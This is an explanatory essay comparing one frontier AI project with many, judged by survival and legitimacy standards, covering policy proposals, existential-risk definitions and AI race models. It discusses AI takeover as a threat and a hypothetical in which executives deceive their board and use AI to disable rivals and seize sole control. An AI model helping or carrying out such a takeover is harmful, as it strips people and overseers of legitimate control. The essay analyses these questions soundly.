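# One project or many: a single frontier AI project judged by survival and by legitimacy

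## What is a single frontier AI project, and who has proposed one?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. As of December 2026, several companies compete to do that work, nearly all of them American or Chinese. A single frontier AI project would replace this competition with one organisation that alone trained frontier systems within some territory, which could be a country, an alliance or the whole world. Supporters mostly hope it would stop developers from hurrying past safety problems to stay ahead, while opponents mostly fear the power it would give to whoever ran it.

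A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights in stages. In the first, pre-training, software feeds the model an enormous amount of text and other data, checks how well it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. After trillions of words, the model has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any task. Later stages train it to follow instructions, write software or carry out long tasks by itself.

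Pre-training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months. People in the field call the amount of computation "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report to the government on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train (Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but many proposals for controlling AI still use a compute threshold, a limit above which training needs permission or is illegal.

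Few organisations can pay for work on this scale. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts the big American technology companies' 2025 spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $420 billion, and cites 2026 projections of more than $1 trillion worldwide and close to $600 billion in the United States. Those sums cover whole data centres, including the ones that serve customers, so they are a poor guide to the price of any one training run. But they show how much spending a newcomer would have to compete with. Copying a finished model, by contrast, costs almost nothing, because anyone who obtains the weights has the model without having paid to train it.

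High costs favour fewer developers, but not necessarily just one. Suppose that training a frontier model costs $100 billion and the market for its services is worth $250 billion. Two firms that split the market equally would take in $125 billion each and make a profit. With a third, each would take in about $83 billion and lose money. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue more generally that a second project has reason to enter if revenues are more than double the costs. Their note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They grant that a single project might still be more efficient because it would avoid duplicated work. But competition may bring enough innovation to make up for the duplication, and antitrust law tends to discourage monopoly anyway.

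So far, several companies are developing frontier AI separately. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest public models, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large ones. Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba, make the best models whose weights anyone can download, though these trail the leading American models by some months. No government has merged its developers into a single project. The US government set up a consortium for its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research, and accepted contributions from competing companies. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the donors, along with the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD.

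### Number, ownership and exclusivity

Arguments about "one project" tend to conflate how many organisations train frontier models, who owns or controls them, and whether anything stops others from joining in. These can vary independently. For most of the twentieth century, a single private company, AT&T, ran nearly all of the American telephone system. The Human Genome Project was public, but nothing barred the private company Celera from sequencing the same genome, and in 1998 Celera set out to do it faster.

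In its useful sense, "centralisation" refers to the number of projects. Hadshar and Davidson use it to mean either merging all existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leader. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people do, though definitions vary. In the online discussion of their note, Davidson gave a sharper test, which is that "there's just one project doing pre-training". By that test, licences and safety rules for many firms are not centralisation. Requiring a regulator's approval for every large training run isn't either, as long as at least two organisations continue training.

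The reader Davidson was replying to did not accept this, and argued that it is centralisation if a central body decides who may train which models, when and by what methods. The objection has some force, since a regulator that turned down every applicant but one would have created a single project. Short of that, a regulator can block other people's models but has none of its own, while the head of a single project controls a model with no comparable rival. Davidson defends the narrow usage on much the same ground, that it picks out the case where one project has sole control of an extremely powerful technology. The distinction seems worth keeping, if only because people who want strict licensing and people who want a monopoly would otherwise appear to want the same thing.

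By this test, a project can be single even if competing companies sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson suggest one possible design in which a central project does only pre-training and safety testing, and must share models close to its best with private companies, which adapt them and sell access. Customers would see an ordinary competitive market, but it would still be a single project because everything on sale would come from one organisation's training runs.

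Exclusivity is the further condition that nobody else is allowed to, or is able to, train comparable systems. Law, force, or control of an input such as advanced chips can secure it. Without exclusivity, a project may happen to be the only one until somebody else finds the money to train a comparable system.

### Who has proposed what

The best-known official text is the *2024 Report to Congress* by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. Its first recommendation, approved by all twelve commissioners, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that would match or beat people in every cognitive domain and "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what most writers call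 superintelligence. Commission researchers still used this definition in *Two Loops* (March 2026).

The details of the recommendation don't call for a single project, though its name suggests one and readers often take it that way. The Commission asked for multiyear contracts and funding for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies", and for a "DX" rating, which gives an order priority over others under the Pentagon's system for allocating industrial supplies. It proposed no merger, no state ownership and no ban on anyone else's training. By the narrow test, this is a subsidised race among several firms. The label has since been used even more loosely. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that by February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, was calling the AI race as a whole "Manhattan Project 2". Someone who invokes the Manhattan Project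 may therefore want only faster development and more funding.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came much closer to a true single project in his 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness", though largely as a forecast. He argued that as AI systems neared superintelligence, the American national security establishment would refuse to leave the work to startups, and that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. Its core researchers would move to a secure site, and the leading laboratories and cloud companies would pool their efforts. He did not insist on state ownership. The companies might keep their shareholders and work for the state as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, so long as the project was in practice a national security undertaking. He also wanted it to include democratic allies.

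Hastings-Woodhouse examines the most direct version, in which the US government brings all AGI development into one project under its own control. She takes no position on whether this would be wise or likely, but asks what safeguards such a project would need.

Other writers speak of a Western or allied project, though Hadshar and Davidson mostly equate "Western" with "US". They do so because Google DeepMind, though based in London, depends on data centres that are mostly in the US, and because they expect AGI too soon for a serious developer to emerge outside the US and China. They add that if frontier developers were spread over more Western countries, merging them would do more good, since rules against racing are harder to enforce across borders. But the merger would also concentrate more power and be less likely to happen.

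In the widest version, governments build AGI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) collects papers on whether that would be desirable and what form would be best. One of them, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a plain-English draft of the treaty. Earlier designs include a Multinational AGI Consortium and a project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded by a group of governments in 1964. A multilateral project is one governed by several states, each with a real say. It need not be the only project in the world, since ten governments could share one while an eleventh carried on alone.

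### The 2026 argument over public ownership

None of these plans has become American policy. In 2026 the political debate in the United States was about who should own the AI companies, which is easily confused with the question of how many there should be.

Around the start of June, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, argued in a New York Times article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, that the public should own a share of these companies. He said they had built their models from humanity's accumulated writing, art and research, mostly without permission or payment. He proposed a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock. The shares would carry votes, and the government would have as many seats on each company's board as the other owners, enough to block decisions that harmed the public.

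The bill followed on 18 June. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders puts the fund's estimated value at $7 trillion and promises everyone in America a first payment of more than $1,000. According to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to every company with AI sales of $200 million or more a year, including those that reach that threshold later. It would thus cover data-centre and robotics firms as well as model developers. Seven commissioners, no more than four of them from one party, would manage the shares. The bill has little chance of passing a Republican Congress, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that day. The Congressional Research Service says the companies or their shareholders might challenge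 it as unconstitutional.

The bill would not merge any companies. It would make large companies split their AI businesses from the rest, leave new developers free to start up, and charge the commissioners with promoting "fair competition" among other goals. That last duty matters because an owner with half of every rival gains little when one takes customers from another, so a commission without that duty might prefer less competition. The commission could also vote its shares in every company at once to hold all of them back. Sanders evidently has something like this in mind when he says that the public must be able to slow AI down. If this worked, the projects would move at a common pace but remain separate.

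The idea of a public stake had support well outside the left. On 5 June President Trump spoke warmly of a "partnership" between the public and the AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026) compared his remarks with the Sanders plan in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. A month later Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its equity to US sovereign funds. As of July the White House had published no details of any plan, according to the Congressional Research Service.

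Adam Thierer rejected all of these proposals in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published ten days before the bill. He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation, and he thinks both rest on the premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work by letting many firms try, whereas officials who co-owned the firms would choose which of them deserved support and which technical approaches went ahead. He prefers to address AI's problems through broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation.

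This is a serious worry about what part-owners do over time, but it is a prediction, and experience with public stakes is more mixed than Thierer acknowledges. The US Commerce Department has put $2 billion into nine quantum computing companies rather than backing a single winner. Chinese government funds have invested in AI firms for more than a decade, often with decision-making rights attached, and China still has many competing developers. These cases show that a government can own part of many rivals without turning them into one. They don't settle the matter, because the stakes are generally far smaller than half, and a state that held half the votes in every developer would have temptations that a minor investor does not.

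The journalist Spencer Ackerman thought answers like Sanders's were too mild. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he likened AI to a weapon of mass destruction that no handful of rich men should hold, and pointed to an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent but kept building it. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he said the owners should get nothing and proposed using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Confiscation would not necessarily produce a single project. When France nationalised dozens of banks and several large industrial groups in 1982, most of them remained separate companies under the same owner.

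The same Act might allow the reverse, a single project with every company still in private hands. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that, read literally, it lets the executive control how essential supplies and services are distributed and compel companies to accept defence contracts. A president could use those powers to claim so much of the country's computing capacity for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model, even without an explicit ban. Whether a president could do this in practice is disputed, especially without the backing of Congress or the courts.

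## What do the survival and legitimacy standards each count as success?

People who disagree about a single project disagree partly about what would count as success. Some mainly want humanity to survive the arrival of advanced AI and stay in charge of its own future. Others also want whoever controls the AI to have a right to that control, and they would call a safe project a failure if its leaders had seized power.

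### Survival, narrow and broad

By the narrow survival standard, the transition to advanced AI succeeds if humanity avoids both extinction and AI takeover, in which AI systems that don't share human aims gain lasting control over humanity's future. The broad standard also requires avoiding permanent tyranny by humans.

The broad version comes from writing on existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) classified dangers by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. An existential risk threatens everyone, and its bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second condition includes futures where nobody dies. In one of Bostrom's examples, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals, and forms a stable and intolerant world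 government that allows only a small part of the good that was possible.

Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists three ways for humanity to lose its potential: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which it never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. According to an article on the EA Forum, Ord also divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them. He calls a dystopia that only some want "enforced", and a lasting dictatorship would normally be of this kind.

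If the head of a successful project used its AI to take over the world, and control then passed to hand-picked successors forever, the transition would still succeed by the narrow standard, because humanity would be alive and the AI would be obeying its owner rather than taking over itself. It would fail by the broad standard, because everyone outside the ruling circle, and all their descendants, would have lost any prospect of living differently. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) points out that automated security and surveillance might let such a regime stay in power without support from the public or even from wider elites.

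Much depends on the word "permanent". Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as an "endurable" risk, despite calling it extremely horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. Hilary Greaves (2023) observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that nobody living under a new dictatorship can be certain how long it will last. She leans towards judging such events by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. A takeover that looked very likely to last would then count as a catastrophe from the start, even if it later collapsed through luck.

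The definitions also differ in how they treat the replacement of humans by AI. Greaves argues that the replacement of humans by other intelligent and sentient beings, including artificial ones, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Ord's definition mentions humanity, but Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* makes clear that he does not think only humans count. Both survival standards are stricter, and count the transition as a failure if AI systems with aims of their own take lasting control, however well those systems fare afterwards.

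Even the broad standard counts some outcomes as successes that many people would call failures. One is a dictatorship that falls after a generation. Another may be a permanent dictatorship whose subjects live long and comfortable lives, because Greaves measures a catastrophe by how much value the future loses, and in this case the loss might be fairly small. Anyone who objects to these outcomes needs a standard that also covers who holds power and how they got it.

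### Accepted, or worth accepting?

By the legitimacy standard, the transition succeeds only if people acquire, hold and use power over AI in ways that those subject to it have adequate reason to accept. The standard covers all three because a government could found a project lawfully and then keep it running after its powers were due to expire, or use its AI to spy on the opposition.

"Adequate reason to accept" is different from acceptance. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) call an institution sociologically legitimate if people widely believe it has a right to rule, and normatively legitimate if it actually has that right. When people argue about whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate, they aren't usually arguing about its popularity. The legitimacy standard is also normative, and advanced AI could make the gap between the two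 senses very wide. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI able to talk almost any unaided person or group into almost any deal. The owner of such a system could win a referendum on the owner's powers without giving anyone a good reason to vote for them. Ord's category of dystopias that most of their inhabitants want raises a similar difficulty.

An institution also needs more than good policies to have a right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane say that a legitimate institution gives people "content-independent" reasons to comply, which hold whether or not they think a particular rule is good. A developer convinced that its next training run would be harmless still has a moral reason to stay below a compute threshold set by a legitimate body. If the body is merely powerful, the developer may have only a self-interested reason to comply, which disappears once it can evade detection.

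Buchanan and Keohane don't require a legitimate institution to be fully just. People disagree too much about justice, and if everyone withheld support from institutions that fell short of their own ideal, no institution could do any good. Every available arrangement for AI has faults, so faults alone can't settle whether people should support one.

### Fair process, good results, and who gets what

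The political scientist Fritz Scharpf separates two kinds of argument for legitimacy. Input-oriented arguments are based on the governed having a say, through elections, representation and leaders who respond to what people want. Output-oriented arguments are based on rulers solving common problems and serving people's interests. Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput", the quality of the process between the two, such as whether officials are accountable, work in the open and consult people.

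The legitimacy standard must require some minimum of input as well as good output. If good results were enough, any usurper who kept everyone alive would pass, and the standard would add nothing to the survival standard. Output arguments are unusually tempting with AI, because a project that prevented human extinction would have solved about as large a common problem as there could be, and its leaders might say that this alone gave them the right to run it. It is harder to say how much input is required. People who agree that results alone aren't enough will still differ over how far very good results can make up for a weak process.

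Results can be fair or unfair, depending on who benefits. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of artificial intelligence but shares the risk from superintelligence. They argue that fairness requires that she also share the benefits if things turn out well. They call this "universal benefit" and extend it to everyone alive at the transition.

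It would compensate the girl for a risk that other people chose on her behalf, but would not give her a say in whether to take that risk. Their paper also gives a separate argument for spreading power. Most people, they suggest, would rather be sure of power over one life, their own, than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of none. So as long as nobody knows who will control advanced AI, most people have reason to favour an arrangement that leaves everyone a decent degree of control over their own affairs.

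Company shares can spread profits widely while leaving decisions to a few people. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies open to investors from around the world should develop AGI under government regulation. In an illustration with invented numbers, every share earns the same profit, but a Class A share carries one vote and a Class C share carries 1,000. One Class C share could outvote 999 Class A shares while earning only as much as one of them. Bostrom wants both profits and votes to spread widely, and he points out that a nationalised American project would leave 95.8 percent of the world's people with no ownership or influence. Such a project could share the benefits by sending each of them a cheque, but the decisions would still belong to Americans, or to a much smaller number of them.

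### Buchanan and Keohane's criteria

Buchanan and Keohane's criteria are a useful, more detailed test of legitimacy because they were written for bodies that govern across borders without a world electorate, such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council.

Their criteria begin with the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. They presume that an institution without this consent is illegitimate. They don't think consent from dictatorships can make an institution legitimate, because an illegitimate government has no legitimacy to pass on. Democratic consent isn't enough either. A weak state may join because staying out would hurt it too much, as many did with the World Trade Organization, and a small country facing the world's only AGI project would find it much harder to refuse. Democracies also tend to neglect foreigners.

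The institution must then satisfy three conditions, at least presumptively:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** It does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, liberty and subsistence.
- **Comparative benefit.** It provides benefits that people couldn't otherwise get. Its claim weakens if a feasible and morally acceptable alternative would do significantly better without excessive costs of changing over.
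- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct does not depart egregiously from its own procedures and stated goals.

Comparative benefit makes the legitimacy of a single project depend partly on facts about safety. If several regulated developers would be just as safe, a monopoly has a weaker claim to obedience, whatever treaty or statute created it. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to buy food, as a failure of integrity. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and investigators accused the UN's oversight bodies of not following the prescribed procedures. An AI project whose charter put safety ahead of speed would also lack integrity if its managers kept skipping safety reviews to meet deadlines.

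Outsiders can rarely check any of this for themselves, so Buchanan and Keohane also require an institution to give reliable information to the people who hold it to account, and to other critics, who may think the wrong people have that job. They note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. If an institution persistently withholds what outsiders need to judge it, they would presume that it is illegitimate, much as a buyer would distrust a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic inspect the car.

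Their presumption in favour of openness is strong but rebuttable, and an AI project could justify keeping some things secret. Publishing the model weights, for example, would give the model to everyone, including people who would misuse it. It is much harder to see how security could justify hiding who gives the AI its instructions or whether it passed its safety tests.

A project that met every criterion would still have more to show. Buchanan and Keohane note that philosophers who write about states usually mean something stronger by legitimacy, including a right to coerce people into complying and to keep other actors out of the institution's domain. They think this is too much to ask of the bodies they study, which mostly have no coercive power. But an exclusive AI project does claim a right to keep others out, which makes it more like a state than like the World Trade Organization.

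### What superintelligence might require of the process

Bostrom and colleagues instead ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's political priorities, whatever those were before. They want whoever governs the transition to have unusual wisdom and technical understanding and be willing to think from first principles. They want rules and norms that can adapt to new circumstances. They also want the ability to decide quickly and act worldwide or, failing that, to slow AI down until ordinary procedures can keep up.

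Consent and accountability aren't on this list, but a democrat can add them, because the paper proposes adjustments to commitments its readers already hold. It also argues that superintelligence could undermine legitimacy, consent, participation and accountability, and that people may have to abandon some existing principles while guarding others more closely. Voting, for example, gives governments information and makes them attend to many different interests. If an AI already knew what everybody wanted, voting might no longer be needed for either purpose, though it might still be valuable in itself. This argument omits that voting also lets people remove rulers whose claims about what everybody wants seem self-serving.

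These requirements conflict most with Buchanan and Keohane's over speed. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it may be desirable to make constitutional changes quickly, and to impose global arrangements far faster than states can negotiate and ratify a treaty. Legislatures and outside critics would have little time to object. The paper also calls for "conditional stabilization", which means that if a coordination failure would otherwise end in catastrophe, somebody must be able to take drastic measures in time, perhaps by establishing a single decision-making authority over the whole world. A supporter of one project could cite all this in its favour. But slowing AI down would also meet the speed requirement and leave more time for consent, so the conflict is greatest for people who believe that no one can control the pace.

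### Constraint, value or means

People who agree on what legitimacy is can still give it different roles. For example, a company's executives might secretly plan to seize control of all frontier AI, and they might be correct that this would make AI takeover less likely.

If legitimacy is a constraint, it rules out the plan, however much safer the plan would make people. If legitimacy is a value to weigh, a large enough reduction in risk could justify the plan, though the definitions alone don't determine how large. If legitimacy is only a means to survival, the executives should worry about whether other people would tolerate the plan. Rivals might sabotage their data centres, staff might leak the weights, or a nuclear-armed government might decide that waiting was too dangerous.

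Buchanan and Keohane's account has elements of all three. They treat human rights as something close to a constraint, since they don't think an institution that abuses them can make up for it by liberalising trade. Yet they also treat legitimacy as a value to be weighed, since they say an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger the more of their conditions it meets and the more fully it meets them. They allow that an institution could fail a condition or two and remain legitimate if life without it would be grim enough. The executives might invoke this exception, since no alternative is grimmer than human extinction. But the exception also requires that there be no feasible and accessible alternative, and that the institution have both the means and the will to correct its fault, and executives who meant to keep their power would lack that will.

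The case for legitimacy as a means is that it promotes stability. Buchanan and Keohane expect support to last longer when people give it for moral reasons, because interests shift and threats lose their credibility. Scharpf likewise connects legitimacy with persuading people not to disobey or protest violently. In the 2025 paper, Bostrom argues that a structure for governing AGI has to keep the relevant actors' support through a period of great strain, and hopes that foreign rivals who can invest in a project will be less hostile to it.

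This argument is probably the most likely to persuade someone who cares only about survival, but it protects people only in proportion to the trouble they can cause. It therefore protects China far more than the girl in Azerbaijan, who can cause almost none. If the project then gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world, even China's objections stop mattering to the project's safety. Legitimacy would then stop being useful as a means just when the project was most powerful. Anyone who thinks the project would still owe the rest of the world something at that point must regard legitimacy as a value or a constraint.

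### Four cases

Two stories, each with two endings, show where the standards differ. In the first, several democracies create a joint project by treaty. Their legislatures approve it after open debate, states outside the treaty have a real say, and inspectors can go anywhere. In the happy ending, the project builds superintelligence safely, shares the benefits with everyone, and gives up its special powers on the agreed date. In the unhappy ending, the same people follow the same rules, but a flaw that nobody could have detected lets the AI take over.

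In the other story, the executives carry out their plan. They deceive their board and government, use their AI to disable every rival, and build superintelligence alone. If things go well, the AI obeys them, everyone becomes richer, and after ten years they hold free elections and step down. If things go badly, a hidden flaw lets the AI take over here too.

| Case | Meets the survival standard? | Meets the legitimacy standard? |
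|---|---|---|
| Authorised, ends well | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised, ends in disaster | No | Yes, judged by process |
| Unauthorised, ends well | Yes | No |
| Unauthorised, ends in disaster | No | No |

Under the survival standard, each story has one ending that passes and one that fails. The treaty project that ends well and the executives who succeed both pass, even on the broad version, because the executives' dictatorship was temporary. Had they never stepped down, they would still have passed the narrow version but probably failed the broad one. Under the legitimacy standard, the treaty project and the executives get different verdicts, whether both stories end well or both end badly. The executives get the same verdict in both of their endings because they took power in the same way each time.

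The authorised disaster is the most debatable entry. The treaty project seems to have stayed legitimate even after it lost control of its AI, provided its members were honest about the danger and the people exposed to it had good reason to accept the risk. Similarly, an elected government that loses a war has failed badly but is still legitimate. Someone who judged legitimacy by output alone would disagree. The approval would have conferred little legitimacy if officials had concealed warnings to win the vote, or if it had come from the wrong people. For example, approval by the US Congress alone would have answered an American's complaint far better than anybody else's.

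The authorised disaster and the unauthorised success are also the only pair that the two standards rank in opposite orders. In hindsight, hardly anyone would prefer the disaster because it was authorised, and a world under AI control has no fair human institutions left. But the executives can't know the outcome when they deceive their board. They are choosing a way of taking power and some probability of catastrophe. If the treaty project would be at least as safe, both standards favour it, so the executives' best defence has to be that their own project would be safer.

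## Why does concern for survival point towards one project?

AI developers that fear losing a race cut back on safety to win, so fewer rivals should mean less pressure to do so. A developer with no close rivals could even stop when its systems became dangerous and wait until it knew how to control them. If it would in fact stop, humanity has a better chance of surviving with one project than with several.

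There is some general evidence that rivalry erodes safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that firms in highly competitive markets tend to under-invest in safety when fixed costs are high, each extra customer costs little to serve, and products gain value as more people use them. Early airlines with thin profit margins, for example, sometimes cut corners on safety to keep fares low. But the report identified no direct studies of safety spending in the AI market. AI developers have themselves worried about competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which expresses concern about AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

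In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but they found no difference. People were, however, more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just chosen it, and those who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

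The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of their analysis but not in another. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Nobody played alone, so the experiment couldn't measure how much safer a lone developer would be. Researchers have relied on mathematical models to estimate that.

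### Racing to the precipice

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

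The maximum, μ, represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams are close in skill, and a team can easily win the race by skimping on precautions. When μ is large, the most skilful team will usually win whatever the others do.

Enmity, written e, is how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

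Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly has a better chance of winning, but a higher chance of disaster if it wins. The race is in equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice, when these two effects cancel out. With n teams, this happens at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

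With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 51 percent. A win is worth 0.5 on average, so it would gain 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, disaster would be one percentage point more likely, which would lower its expected payoff by the same 0.005. Both teams would be better off if they could agree to take every precaution. Each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5 instead of 0.25. But either team could then gain by taking slightly fewer precautions than agreed.

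With five teams, the formula gives s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The formula doesn't apply to a single team, because it assumes competition. A lone team wins whatever it does, so it has no reason to choose anything less than complete safety, and the chance of disaster is zero. That result depends on the assumptions that complete safety is possible and that a lone team loses nothing by waiting for it.

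The formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so halving enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams. With e = 0.5, two teams take every precaution, while five run a 60 percent risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, as well as merging teams.

More surprisingly, the race gets more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take extra risks to compensate. If every team knows everyone's, the best team wins, and it sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by e. If it took more precautions, the runner-up would have reason to cut its own and overtake. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ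 = 2 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

According to the paper's abstract, extra teams are especially dangerous when risk-taking matters more than skill. Under the paper's formulas, however, going from two teams to five adds little danger when skill hardly matters, because two teams are already very reckless. It also adds little when skill matters enormously, because even five teams then take nearly every precaution. When nobody knows any capabilities, the added danger is greatest between these extremes, when μ is exactly twice e, as in the table.

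Extra teams can even lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, with μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take big risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

### Newer models

Later models mostly agree that a race is dangerous, but not that every additional rival makes it more so.

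Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every developer ends up with an AI, and that the least restrained one determines the chance of catastrophe for all of them. A developer more careful than the rest gives up power without making anyone safer, so they all end up equally reckless. In a worked example, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

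1 / (1 + [N² / (N − 1)] × [(1 + π/N) / (α × π)])

where N is the number of developers, π is the value of winning relative to the harm of a catastrophe, and α is how strongly a small advantage in power affects who wins. With π = 0.1 and α = 30, two developers run a risk of 42 percent and five run a risk of 32 percent. A slight advantage is less likely to beat four rivals than one, while dying is just as bad however many others die too. A lone developer would still be the safest. But if this model is right, a government that merged five companies into two would make things worse, and would have to go all the way to one to make them better.

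Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion about extra rivals. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting an industry into more firms moves resources towards speed. Past a certain number of firms, they all race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well join and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn of disaster while investing billions in AI. Merging firms is one remedy in this model. Another is a public project that puts safety first, which could lead private firms to be more careful even though it adds a competitor.

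Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, starts from a scenario in which three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan takes these figures as inputs from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The model then gives a risk of 53 percent for two labs and 81 percent for four or five. If all three labs had to follow a common limit on the share of their computing power used to make AI more capable, and they set that limit to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent.

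In Gan's model, a single lab would choose the same pace as three labs under the common rule, so a merger is no safer than a limit that binds everyone. Three separate labs would also be much safer, at 12 percent, if arriving first didn't help them win the commercial prize. The number of labs seems to matter largely because they are competing for a prize that arriving first helps them win.

Rivals might even restrain each other without any rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. If their AI gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They race when that risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms that are equally advanced can pause together at the limit of what is safe. At risk levels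 in between, they could either race or pause.

Secrecy makes this restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues arises because their teams choose a safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and react. The second assumption is more realistic for AI companies, which release new models every few months. But the danger can restrain firms only if they believe in it, and even that may not be enough. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be, because it would harm the loser as much as the winner.

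### Would a lone developer slow down?

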